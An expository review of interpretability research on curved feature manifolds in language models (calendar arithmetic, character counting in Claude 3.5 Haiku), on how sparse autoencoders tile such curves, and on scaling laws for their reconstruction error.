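A model could use a continuous circle to do calendar arithmetic. Small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, place numbers on circles and add their angles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Kantamneni and Tegmark, calls this the "Clock" algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on such networks. If each month is 30 degrees, August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months means adding 180 degrees. The total, 420 degrees, is the same angle as 60 degrees, which is February.

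Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B gets to February differently, by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into a month. To locate the calculation, they searched for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable results. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, the starting month and the interval were both available at the final token. Just after it, they could no longer swap the starting month cleanly, but they could swap the answer. The circle for the answer didn't reliably appear at that position until layers 22 to 25.

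The strongest evidence came from moving results between calendar questions and ordinary sums. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", and its accuracy was close to normal for such questions. When they moved the result of a month question into an ordinary sum, Llama never answered with a month, and in over 60% of cases it gave either the expected number or a number exactly 100 too high. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but led to different numbers, a difference that a position on a circle of twelve months could not have preserved.

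The addition itself does involve circles, but they follow the decimal system. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there, which respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and larger round numbers. One of them, for example, fires for both 06:00 and 16:00. Disabling the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%.

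Levy and Geva, in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), had already found evidence that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent numbers in base 10, with a separate circle for each digit. Moving a digit's representation five steps around its circle often changed the number as expected. Kantamneni and Tegmark described numbers as lying on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size.

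Feucht and colleagues' result is compatible with the patching by Engels and colleagues, who changed the named day or month in earlier layers. Llama can take the month's identity from that plane, turn it into a number and add. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and forward intervals, and didn't work out how 14 becomes February. Still, their experiments remove the main reason to think the model needs a continuous calendar circle.

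Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, suggest that in arithmetic, activations often form a shape that the model's output does not depend on. They studied addition and multiplication in three models and separated four claims: that a concept is decodable, that its activations form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to this concept and not to a related one, and that the output depends on the shape. The third claim can be hard to establish. In $23 \times 17 = 391$, the final digit 1 comes from $3 \times 7 = 21$, so an apparent circle for the final digit might belong to the partial product 21.

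To test this, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related concepts and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger. By that rule, only 19% of 1,330 cases had a shape of their own, where a case is one concept in one model, task and layer, with the activations prepared in one way. Only 46 cases met all four conditions. These figures depend on strict thresholds and on which related concepts were chosen, and a digit that is fully determined by another quantity is almost certain to fail. There is stronger evidence in a simpler comparison: removing a shape changed the output about as often when the shape belonged to the concept (41%) as when it came from a related one (42%).

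### Irreducible in the plane, reducible outside it

Several models arrange the weekdays in a circle, and in two of them the plane of the circle carries the day's identity to later layers. Both findings are well supported, but the claim that the weekday is a continuous variable now has little support. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on months, and the results could be different for a continuous quantity such as colour.

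Whether the feature is irreducible depends on how many dimensions one counts. Engels and colleagues calculated both scores in planes. Suppose a model has seven separate directions, evenly spaced in one plane, and uses only one at a time. No rotation makes the two coordinates independent, and no line passes through more than two of the seven points, so the feature counts as irreducible. Yet it consists of seven one-dimensional features that never occur together. If the same seven directions were at right angles, like the axes for breeds of dog, they would be reducible under the definition.

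The weekdays in Llama lie between these two cases. Their seven averages span six dimensions, although the circle is clearest in a plot of just two. In six dimensions, a flat five-dimensional slice can pass through any six of the points and miss the seventh. If the clusters are tight enough, that day and the other six then count as a mixture under the definition, and the remaining days can be separated in the same way. The patching experiments still give some reason to focus on the plane, because a patch worked almost fully even with everything outside the plane set to its average. But irreducibility in the plane measures how tightly the days are packed together, and seven separate directions can be irreducible there as easily as a circle can.

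An ordinary dictionary could represent such an arrangement with one atom per day and one active latent at a time. The order of the days would appear only in the angles between atoms, but the reconstruction would lose nothing important. Weekdays are therefore weak evidence that one-dimensional atoms cause the failures of sparse autoencoders. Stronger evidence would require a variable whose intermediate values the model uses, such as a running count of the characters in a line of text.

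## What does a sparse dictionary do with a curved feature?

A sparse dictionary can reproduce a curve closely by tiling it, that is, covering it with many latents that each respond to one stretch. No single latent then describes the whole feature. A small calculation with a circle shows why the training objective favours this outcome.

### Atoms around a circle

Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and $n$ atoms of length one point at evenly spaced angles in its plane. As in standard designs, latents can't be negative. If only one latent may be active, the best value for a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest atom is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The average error around the circle is

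$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

The error is about 0.18 with four atoms, 0.065 with seven and 0.023 with twelve. Doubling the number of atoms cuts the error to roughly a quarter.

If two latents may be active, three atoms are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, because every point lies between two neighbouring atoms. More atoms can't reduce the error, but they do reduce the L1 penalty. With $n$ evenly spaced atoms, the two activations sum to 1 when the point lies on an atom and to $1/\cos(\pi/n)$ when it lies midway between two, which is 2 for three atoms and 1.04 for twelve. Averaged over the circle, the sum falls from 1.65 with three atoms to 1.02 with twelve. An L1 autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by splitting the circle among more atoms, although going beyond twelve can reduce the penalty by only about another 2%.

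TopK has no such penalty. If two slots were always free for the circle, a fourth atom would not help. But the circle shares the slots with every other feature in the input. With twelve atoms, one active latent reconstructs the circle with an error of 2.3%, which frees the second slot for another feature. Both objectives therefore reward using more atoms than the circle has dimensions.

### How a Claude model counts characters

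The weekday circle is a poor test of this, since the model may simply have seven directions that happen to lie in a ring. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies a better candidate, which is how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. Many documents have a fixed line width. To continue one correctly, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is a list of tokens with no lengths attached. The researchers took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

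They first looked for relevant latents in a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers. Out of 10 million latents, ten responded to position in the line. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters into the line, and another from about 45 to 65. At most positions two were active at once, and the ranges grew wider towards the end of the line.

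This overlap suggested a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions contained 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those dimensions the counts form a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles. The ten latents reproduce all 150 points well, apart from slight kinks near the atoms.

The model represents the count along a curve that bends through a few dimensions, which is a compromise between using one direction for all the counts and using a separate direction for each. Keeping 150 values distinguishable along one direction would require very long vectors for the high counts, while giving each count its own perpendicular direction would require 150 dimensions. A linear probe would not have revealed the curve. A probe trained to predict the count from the activation had an $R^2$ of 0.985, which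 might suggest that the model stores the count as a length along one direction.

The bending also helps the model compute. To notice that a line is nearly full, it has to compare the current count $c$ with the line width $w$. As a simplified case, place both on a circle, at angles $c\alpha$ and $w\alpha$. An attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, compares two vectors by passing them through a matrix and taking a dot product. If the matrix rotates the count by $5\alpha$, the result is proportional to

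$$\cos\big((w - c - 5)\,\alpha\big)$$

which peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width. If $c$ and $w$ were each a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product has no peak at any particular distance.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Haiku that rotate the count curve so that a count lines up with a slightly larger line width. One head isn't precise enough, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. Later in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

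Several interventions support this account. Removing the count subspace from an early layer had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Some of the counting heads attend to the previous line break, but in code listings they attend to the string "@@" instead, so the researchers predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the line-break prediction. It did, by drawing the heads' attention away from the previous line break. A few other code-like pairs of characters also disrupted the prediction, but most of the 180 pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

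The character count is better evidence against one-dimensional features than the weekdays are. The attention heads rotate the whole curve at once, at any line width, so the computation uses the order and spacing of the counts. The count still adds to the rest of the activation, so it contradicts only one of the three claims in the sparse linear dictionary assumption. The evidence comes from one proprietary model, Haiku, and one task, which the researchers chose partly because Haiku does it so well.

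Gurnee and colleagues first tried to work out the mechanism with probes and patching alone. They made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. The latents showed them which quantities to look for, even though no single latent represents the count. But describing the mechanism in terms of latents splits one rotation into many interactions between pairs of latents. The researchers call the extra effort of understanding it that way a "complexity tax".

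### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ask how often dictionaries behave like this and whether they could do better. Most of the group work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They assume that an activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, $m_i$ is a position on the manifold for concept $i$, and $f_i$ places that manifold in the activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the usual assumption of one-dimensional features. The model is still additive and sparse, like Engels and colleagues' revised formula. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real networks satisfy this model, and they acknowledge using the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in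 hope.

The dimension $k$ of the flat space that contains the manifold is what matters for a dictionary. A circle has one degree of freedom, the angle, but it spans a plane, so $k = 2$. A dictionary *captures* a manifold if a fixed group of at most $k$ atoms reconstructs every point on it with small error. The alternative is tiling, which takes two forms.

| | Latents used for the whole manifold | Latents active at one point |
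|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most $k$ | The same group everywhere |
| Shattering | Many more than $k$ | One or a few, with little overlap between regions |
| Dilution | Many more than $k$ | Several, overlapping heavily with those nearby |

The twelve atoms around the circle are an example of shattering if only one fires at a time. Dilution is the hardest of the three to interpret, because several latents duplicate one another in every region and no small group of them accounts for the whole feature.

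The definition of capture is strict enough that a standard autoencoder can't capture a circle centred on the origin with two atoms. Its latents are non-negative, so combinations of two atoms cover less than half of the circle. It needs at least three atoms, or four if they lie along perpendicular axes, so using slightly more than $k$ atoms isn't a sign of failure.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a sparse dictionary can capture a manifold under three conditions. The dictionary must contain $k$ atoms that span exactly the flat space the manifold lies in, the reconstruction error must be small, and the cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary must be below $1/(2k-1)$. This limit is 1/3 for a circle ($k=2$) and 1/11 for a six-dimensional space like the one for character counts. Tiling a circle with twelve evenly spaced atoms breaks the third condition, because neighbouring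 atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.87.

The theorem assumes that training has produced a spanning group, but whether training does so is the main thing one would want to know. Shi and colleagues point out that no such group appears in the measurements on real dictionaries, and that the proof replaces the trained encoder with matching pursuit. So the theorem describes when a good dictionary would suffice, but doesn't predict that an autoencoder will learn one.

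To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each sample was the sum of points from four of these manifolds. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million samples, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents. For each manifold, they then picked the few atoms that best explained its true contribution and measured how well those atoms alone reconstructed that contribution.

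By this measure, capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and with many more, the autoencoder moved into dilution. However, four of these manifolds together need between ten and eleven dimensions on average. Four active latents provide only about one per manifold, so complete spanning groups can't be firing together. The peak looks more like the best compromise available than capture as defined. The test is also easy in that the features barely need superposition, since the 48 flat spaces have 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available.

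### Five designs on Llama

In their main experiment, Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 500 million tokens and about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and analysed the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. For temperatures, ages, years, colours, weekdays and places, they filled in templates such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" and recorded the activation at the last token. For formality, sentence length and political bias, they used existing or generated texts.

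They then repeated the test with a growing number of atoms. Averaged over the concepts and designs, the variance explained kept rising well after the number of atoms passed the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, before levelling off. None of the five designs captured the manifolds compactly, including the Matryoshka design, which did so much to reduce absorption. This suggests that changing how an autoencoder enforces sparsity won't be enough.

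Like the counting latents in Haiku, individual latents each responded to a limited range that overlapped with their neighbours' ranges. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the decade and others that fired on years with the same final digit. Bhalla and colleagues count this as tiling of a helix. But other researchers have found separate circles for separate digits in Llama, so the model may represent a year as a combination of a decade and a digit. In that case, several groups of latents would be the correct representation, and the number of atoms would overstate the dilution.

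The templates also limit the result because, if only the temperature changes between prompts, the activations can vary only with the temperature, and a smooth response will trace a curve. Finding the curve doesn't show that the model treats it as a unit. Bhalla and colleagues therefore steered activations along several of the curves and found that the outputs changed smoothly, for instance from "cold" to "warm" to "hot". This shows that the activations affect the output, but as with the weekdays, smooth outputs are weak evidence about what happens between the points. All of these results come from one layer of one model, and Bhalla and colleagues didn't study any concept in as much detail as Gurnee and colleagues studied character counts.

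Dictionaries can reconstruct curves, as when ten latents reconstruct the curve for 150 character counts. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a dictionary that reconstructs activations well has to preserve their geometry. But a single latent can't describe a curve, because it covers only one stretch of it. Using one-dimensional atoms for a curved feature may therefore add little reconstruction error but make the feature much harder to interpret.

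### Does curvature explain the known failures?

Bhalla and colleagues go further and argue that this geometry explains why dictionaries differ between runs, why steering with single latents works badly, and why automatic descriptions of latents are often poor. The explanation is plausible for all three problems, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

For a perfect circle, the argument about runs is right in principle, since turning all the atoms by the same angle changes neither the error nor the penalty. Bhalla and colleagues also compared dictionaries, though of different designs rather than from different runs of one design. The atoms matched poorly, and so did the latents' activity on ordinary text, but the activity matched well on points from a single manifold. Some of that agreement is unavoidable, since every latent depends mainly on the same variable on those points.

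The best-studied curve, the character count, is evidence against the claim. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided it into very similar ranges. They suggest that the start of the line of text determines the first latent, which in turn determines the rest. A circle has no such starting point, but five of the nine concepts that Bhalla and colleagues tested are lines, which do. Gurnee and colleagues did find some splitting, with three latents that covered the same range of about 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to the width of the line of text.

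Results from Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest that curvature isn't the main cause of instability. In their dictionaries for GPT-2, L1 training produced far fewer unstable latents than TopK, and TopK produced more of them as the number of active latents rose. These dictionaries were all trained on the same activations, so the curves were the same, and L1 doesn't favor one rotation of a circle any more than TopK does. Curvature could still matter more in some designs than in others, for example if TopK tiles a curve more coarsely. But Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no concepts, and most of those latents were unstable. Together with their artificial example of straight features in a shared plane, this means that instability is not a sign of curvature.

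There is better evidence that curvature matters for steering. Wurgaft and colleagues found that steering along the curve worked better than steering in a straight line for weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. When they searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, the resulting paths followed the curve more closely than a straight line did. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model predicting numbers from distributions with different averages. Steering in a straight line pushed the predictions away from the target distribution.

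But all of these experiments steered along a straight line between two average activations, not with a latent from a sparse autoencoder, so they don't test the claim directly. On the circle, adding the atom $(0, 1)$ at full strength to $(1, 0)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is only halfway round to the target and 41% too long. Switching off the original latent at the same time puts the activation exactly on the target. With twelve atoms, one could also move around the circle by fading out each latent while fading in the next, and the length would never fall below about 0.97. The problem is therefore steering with one latent alone, and a tiled dictionary still contains the latents needed to steer well. Curvature is also not the only reason for poor results, since Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering just by choosing and labelling latents differently.

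Automatic descriptions, like single latents, can be accurate about one stretch of a curve and miss the rest. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, gives two examples from the temperature curve. The latent at one end is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and the one at the other end has a similar label for extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but someone who reads them separately won't learn that the latents belong to one scale. The counting latents were even harder to interpret, because Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks and could tell them apart only after testing them on text with known line widths.

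Many poor descriptions probably have another cause. Gerasimov and colleagues found that descriptions of stable latents were 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect score as descriptions of unstable ones. The descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. Latents that respond to fragments of words don't look like pieces of a scale such as temperature or age. Descriptions can also score well when there is nothing to describe, as they did for the GPT-2 with random weights.

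### Putting the pieces back together

To find which latents belong together when a dictionary has divided a curve among many of them, Engels and colleagues grouped atoms with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is unreliable, because atoms that span a space can be perpendicular and atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. They look instead at which latents fire together.

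Simple counts of joint firing are misleading too. Two latents may fire together only because both accompany a third, and a latent that fires on almost everything will accompany every other. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each latent has a state $s_i$, equal to 1 if it is active and $-1$ if not, and the probability of a whole pattern is

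$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the direct relation between latents $i$ and $j$ once the others are taken into account. A positive coupling means they tend to fire together, and a negative one means they tend to exclude each other. The couplings within a group should be mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution. The method groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether each group's activity is low-dimensional.

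In a test on nine latents from Llama, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the couplings separated the groups clearly, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. Similarity of direction failed to separate them, perhaps partly because the test used only three latents per concept. Three directions spread around a circle all point away from one another, whereas in a full ring each would be similar to its neighbours. Engels and colleagues did find the weekday circle in GPT-2 by similarity of direction.

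When applied without labels to a whole BatchTopK dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and uncertainty in scientific writing.

Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach "a workaround, not a solution". Many latents respond to parts of several concepts, which blurs the couplings, and the groups can only be as good as the tiling that training happened to produce. They also found that real dictionaries are in the dilution state, which leaves the least clear pattern. Goodfire adds in its summary that processing a finished dictionary is probably not the most efficient way to find manifolds, and that it is working on designs to find them directly.

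Shi and colleagues object that the Ising model gives every pattern of active latents some probability, while TopK allows only patterns with exactly $k$ active latents. If exactly one of three latents must be active and the first two are off, the third has to be on, even if the features are unrelated. The fitted couplings can therefore reflect the autoencoder's design as well as the features. This affects the artificial experiments more than the search in Llama, which uses BatchTopK and so lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

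Even perfect couplings would show only which latents belong together, not whether they are pieces of one continuous variable. Latents that tile a continuous curve exclude one another, but so do latents for separate alternatives, such as breeds of dog. If the alternatives lie in a plane, as the days of the week roughly do, the group will also pass the check for low dimension. Telling the two cases apart takes experiments on the model, like those on character counts.

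## What does the unreconstructed part of an activation show?

Part of the residual shrinks as dictionaries grow, and this part probably consists mostly of rare features that smaller dictionaries leave out. Another part hardly shrinks over the widths that researchers have trained. It could come from something in the activations other than a sparse sum of directions, or from badly learned atoms.

### The scaling law and its floor

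Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes on a late layer of GPT-4 and found that one formula fits their errors. With $n$ latents in the dictionary and $k$ active on each input, it is

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\, n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

Here $L$ is the squared error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. The first term falls as the dictionary widens. $A(k)$ sets its size, and the exponent $\alpha(k)$ sets how fast it falls. $B(k)$ is the floor, the error that would remain however wide the dictionary became if the formula held at every width.

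With Gao and colleagues' constants and $k = 50$, the formula becomes roughly $1.68\, n^{-0.181} + 0.19$. Doubling the number of latents, $n$, cuts the first term by only 12%, and halving that term takes about 46 times as many latents. At 16 million latents the first term is 0.08, so the 0.19 floor makes up about 70% of the predicted error. Increasing the number of active latents, $k$, lowers the floor slowly, from 0.20 at $k = 32$ to 0.17 at $k = 256$. The formula applies only while $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

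If every activation were a sum of at most $k$ one-dimensional features from a finite list, a wide enough dictionary could contain the whole list and reconstruct every activation with zero error. An error that stays above zero at every width therefore looks like evidence against the assumption, but it could also mean only that some inputs have more than $k$ active features.

Gao and colleagues did not expect the error to have a floor. They added one because their formula fitted much better with it, and suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, with pure noise as the extreme case. To see how noise behaves, they trained autoencoders on random Gaussian vectors of 768 numbers, the same length as GPT-2 small's activations. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting width exponents as about -0.04 for the noise and -0.26 for GPT-2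 small. At those rates, making a dictionary 64 times as wide removes 15% of the error on noise and 66% of the error on activations.

An error that falls by 15% over such a range looks almost flat, so a fitted floor may be a decline too slow to detect. There is no floor at unlimited width. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with atoms in every direction could reconstruct any activation perfectly with one active latent, although we would learn nothing about the network from it. $B(k)$ therefore describes the error over the widths tested and is not a proved limit.

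### How much of the residual is linear?

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the residual using public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map that predicts the residual from the activation, then tested it on new activations. The map explained 15 to 72% of the residual's variance, explaining less of it for wider autoencoders and for those with more active latents. The residual's squared length was easier to predict, with 70 to 95% of its variance explained. Wide and narrow autoencoders also mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

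If a linear map can predict the residual well from the activation, this suggests that the dictionary is missing whole directions. For example, if activations have three numbers and the dictionary covers only the first two, the residual is $(0, 0, x_3)$, which a linear map predicts exactly. Shrinkage would also be linearly predictable, but the predicted residual would then point the same way as the activation, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

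Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the linear map can't predict the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, its share of the total variance stayed roughly constant as the dictionary widened at a fixed L0. In the other layers they examined, it fell somewhat. They fitted a power law with a floor to the total error in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. This floor was higher than the constant nonlinear error, so if the trend continued, even a huge dictionary would leave some linearly predictable error.

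To explain the pattern, they divide the residual into three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{absent features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}$$

Absent features are those too rare for the dictionary to have learned. The dense part is anything in the activation that a few directions cannot represent, such as noise or nonlinear features. The introduced error comes from using the wrong atoms or the wrong values for features the dictionary does contain. Widening the dictionary reduces only the error from absent features.

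Separating the parts requires two assumptions. If the absent features and the dense part lie in a subspace perpendicular to the learned features, a linear map can recover both exactly. If the introduced error also can't be predicted linearly, it equals the nonlinear error, and any linear error left at very large widths is the dense part.

The argument is weakest in assuming a subspace perpendicular to the learned atoms. These dictionaries have at least 16,000 atoms, while Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the atoms probably span the whole space. The assumption can therefore hold only approximately, in which case the nonlinear error overstates the introduced error.

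Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations made from a real dictionary's atoms plus known amounts of noise. The estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced error. The method failed on sums of random directions (100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions). Even without noise, when the only fault was missing features, the linear map left part of the activation unexplained. Nonlinear error can therefore appear when every feature is one-dimensional and the dictionary is merely incomplete. However, random directions may be a poor model of real features, as earlier work on how models respond to altered activations had found.

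The two kinds of error differ somewhat in content. New autoencoders trained on each left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained, and the latents for the nonlinear error were slightly harder to describe. We would expect this if the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but the differences are small.

Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary but replaced its encoder with a stronger one, which chose the active atoms step by step. The total error fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error barely changed. A better encoder made just as little difference on Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data, where every feature was one-dimensional. So error that remains with a better encoder is not, by itself, evidence against the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions.

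### Latents that are active much of the time

The latents that dictionaries do learn give more direct evidence of dense structure. Some fire on more than a tenth of tokens, and it was unclear whether these dense latents were a fault of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared again. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

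Some of these latents have clear functions. Several track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text. In layer 25, about a fifth of them raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair tracks the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. Removing this pair's direction lowered the entropy, and the effect was much weaker when the researchers froze the normalisation step through which the direction seems to act. Position and uncertainty matter at every token, so it makes sense for a model to always represent them.

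Other dense latents seem to change their meaning from one text to another. They come in pairs, and the active member often switches when the topic changes. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one member of a pair and used a language model to judge which member's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, its verdict was uncertain in only 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a direction might mark whichever topic is current. If so, the activation could still be a sum of directions, but no fixed label would be correct for that direction.

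A variable such as position can be one-dimensional without being sparse. An ordinary dictionary can represent it with a pair of opposite latents, as in Dorrell's analysis, and most of the densest latents form such pairs. Such a variable uses an active latent on many inputs, but the pair reconstructs it, so it doesn't add to the residual. Some features therefore aren't sparse, but that doesn't explain the floor. A dense part that stays in the residual would have to be spread over too many dimensions for a few pairs to cover.

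Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of many sparse features. If so, those latents would not be evidence against sparsity.

### Does curvature predict the error?

Zaher and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from the curved shape of the activations. They studied 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers had autoencoders of only two widths, too few to estimate the error floor $B$, so they left it out and calculated how fast each layer's error fell with width at an L0 of 50.

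They compared these exponents with the intrinsic dimension and curvature of each layer's activations, measured on separate text. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the activations vary locally. To measure curvature, they fitted a flat surface to each point's 30 nearest neighbours, then another to its 200 nearest, and recorded how much more of the variance the second fit missed.

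Curvature was the best single predictor. It accounted for 98% of the variation between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model, compared with 88% and 81% for intrinsic dimension. Layers with higher curvature gained less from extra latents.

Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so anything that changes smoothly with depth might score well. A flexible function of layer number alone accounted for 99% of the variation in both models. Zaher and colleagues therefore predicted blocks of consecutive layers that the fit had not used, also leaving out the layers next to each block. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the results were:

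| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Best function of depth | -0.29 | 0.18 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Curvature and intrinsic dimension | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Geometry is clearly better than the baselines at predicting unseen layers, but it didn't predict the variation that remained after fitting a flexible function of depth. The baselines were also all functions of depth, so another property of the layers, such as the number of features in each, might predict unseen layers as well as geometry does.

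It is also unclear whether the curvature measure detects curved features. A wider neighbourhood contains activations with different combinations of active features, so the activations spread out in new directions. The measure would therefore probably detect curvature even in activations built entirely from one-dimensional features.

Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in 128 dimensions, varying curvature and intrinsic dimension independently. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents and total widths of 256 to 4,096 latents. They analysed the 113 curved manifolds with an intrinsic dimension of at least seven, because 32 active latents can cover the bending of lower-dimensional ones. Intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in error at the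 largest width, and intrinsic dimension for 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed the 13 flat manifolds almost perfectly.

Adding atoms reduces the error more slowly when the points have a higher intrinsic dimension. If one latent is active and the points' directions vary along $D$ dimensions, the gap between neighbouring atoms shrinks as $n^{-1/D}$ and the squared error as $n^{-2/D}$, where $n$ is the number of atoms. Doubling $n$ therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter for a circle, where $D = 1$, but reduces it by only 7% when $D = 20$.

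The same argument rules out a permanent floor on the error. A sum of a few atoms lies in a flat subspace, and the gap between that subspace and a curved surface depends on the squared distance to nearby atoms, which goes to zero as atoms fill the surface. The error on a circle, for example, goes to zero even though the circle is curved. Zaher and colleagues reason that a curved surface bends away from the subspace even when there are infinitely many atoms, but they conclude only that extra width reduces the residual slowly over the range that researchers can train. They leave open whether a floor persists beyond that range.

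Six layers had enough widths to fit a floor. In each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors, but three layers would fall into that order by chance one time in six. Adding the floor also changed the exponents a great deal. In the 2B model, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. Curvature therefore seems to predict the original exponents mainly because it is associated with the floor.

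Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model family and only estimated its geometry from nearest neighbours. They also point out that Google trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and those with a million latents on 16 billion. Gao and colleagues' estimate of how training needs grow with width implies that the largest needed about 60 billion. Undertraining the widest dictionaries makes the error level off early, as if it had reached a floor. Engels and colleagues used dictionaries from the same collection when they found a constant nonlinear error in Gemma, so undertraining may have affected that result too.

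### Could curves use up the new latents?

Curves might also increase the error indirectly, by taking latents away from rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a budget problem. Feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ of the $N$ latents, which leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ whenever it occurs. The best dictionary minimises

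$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so it leaves out absorption and superposition.

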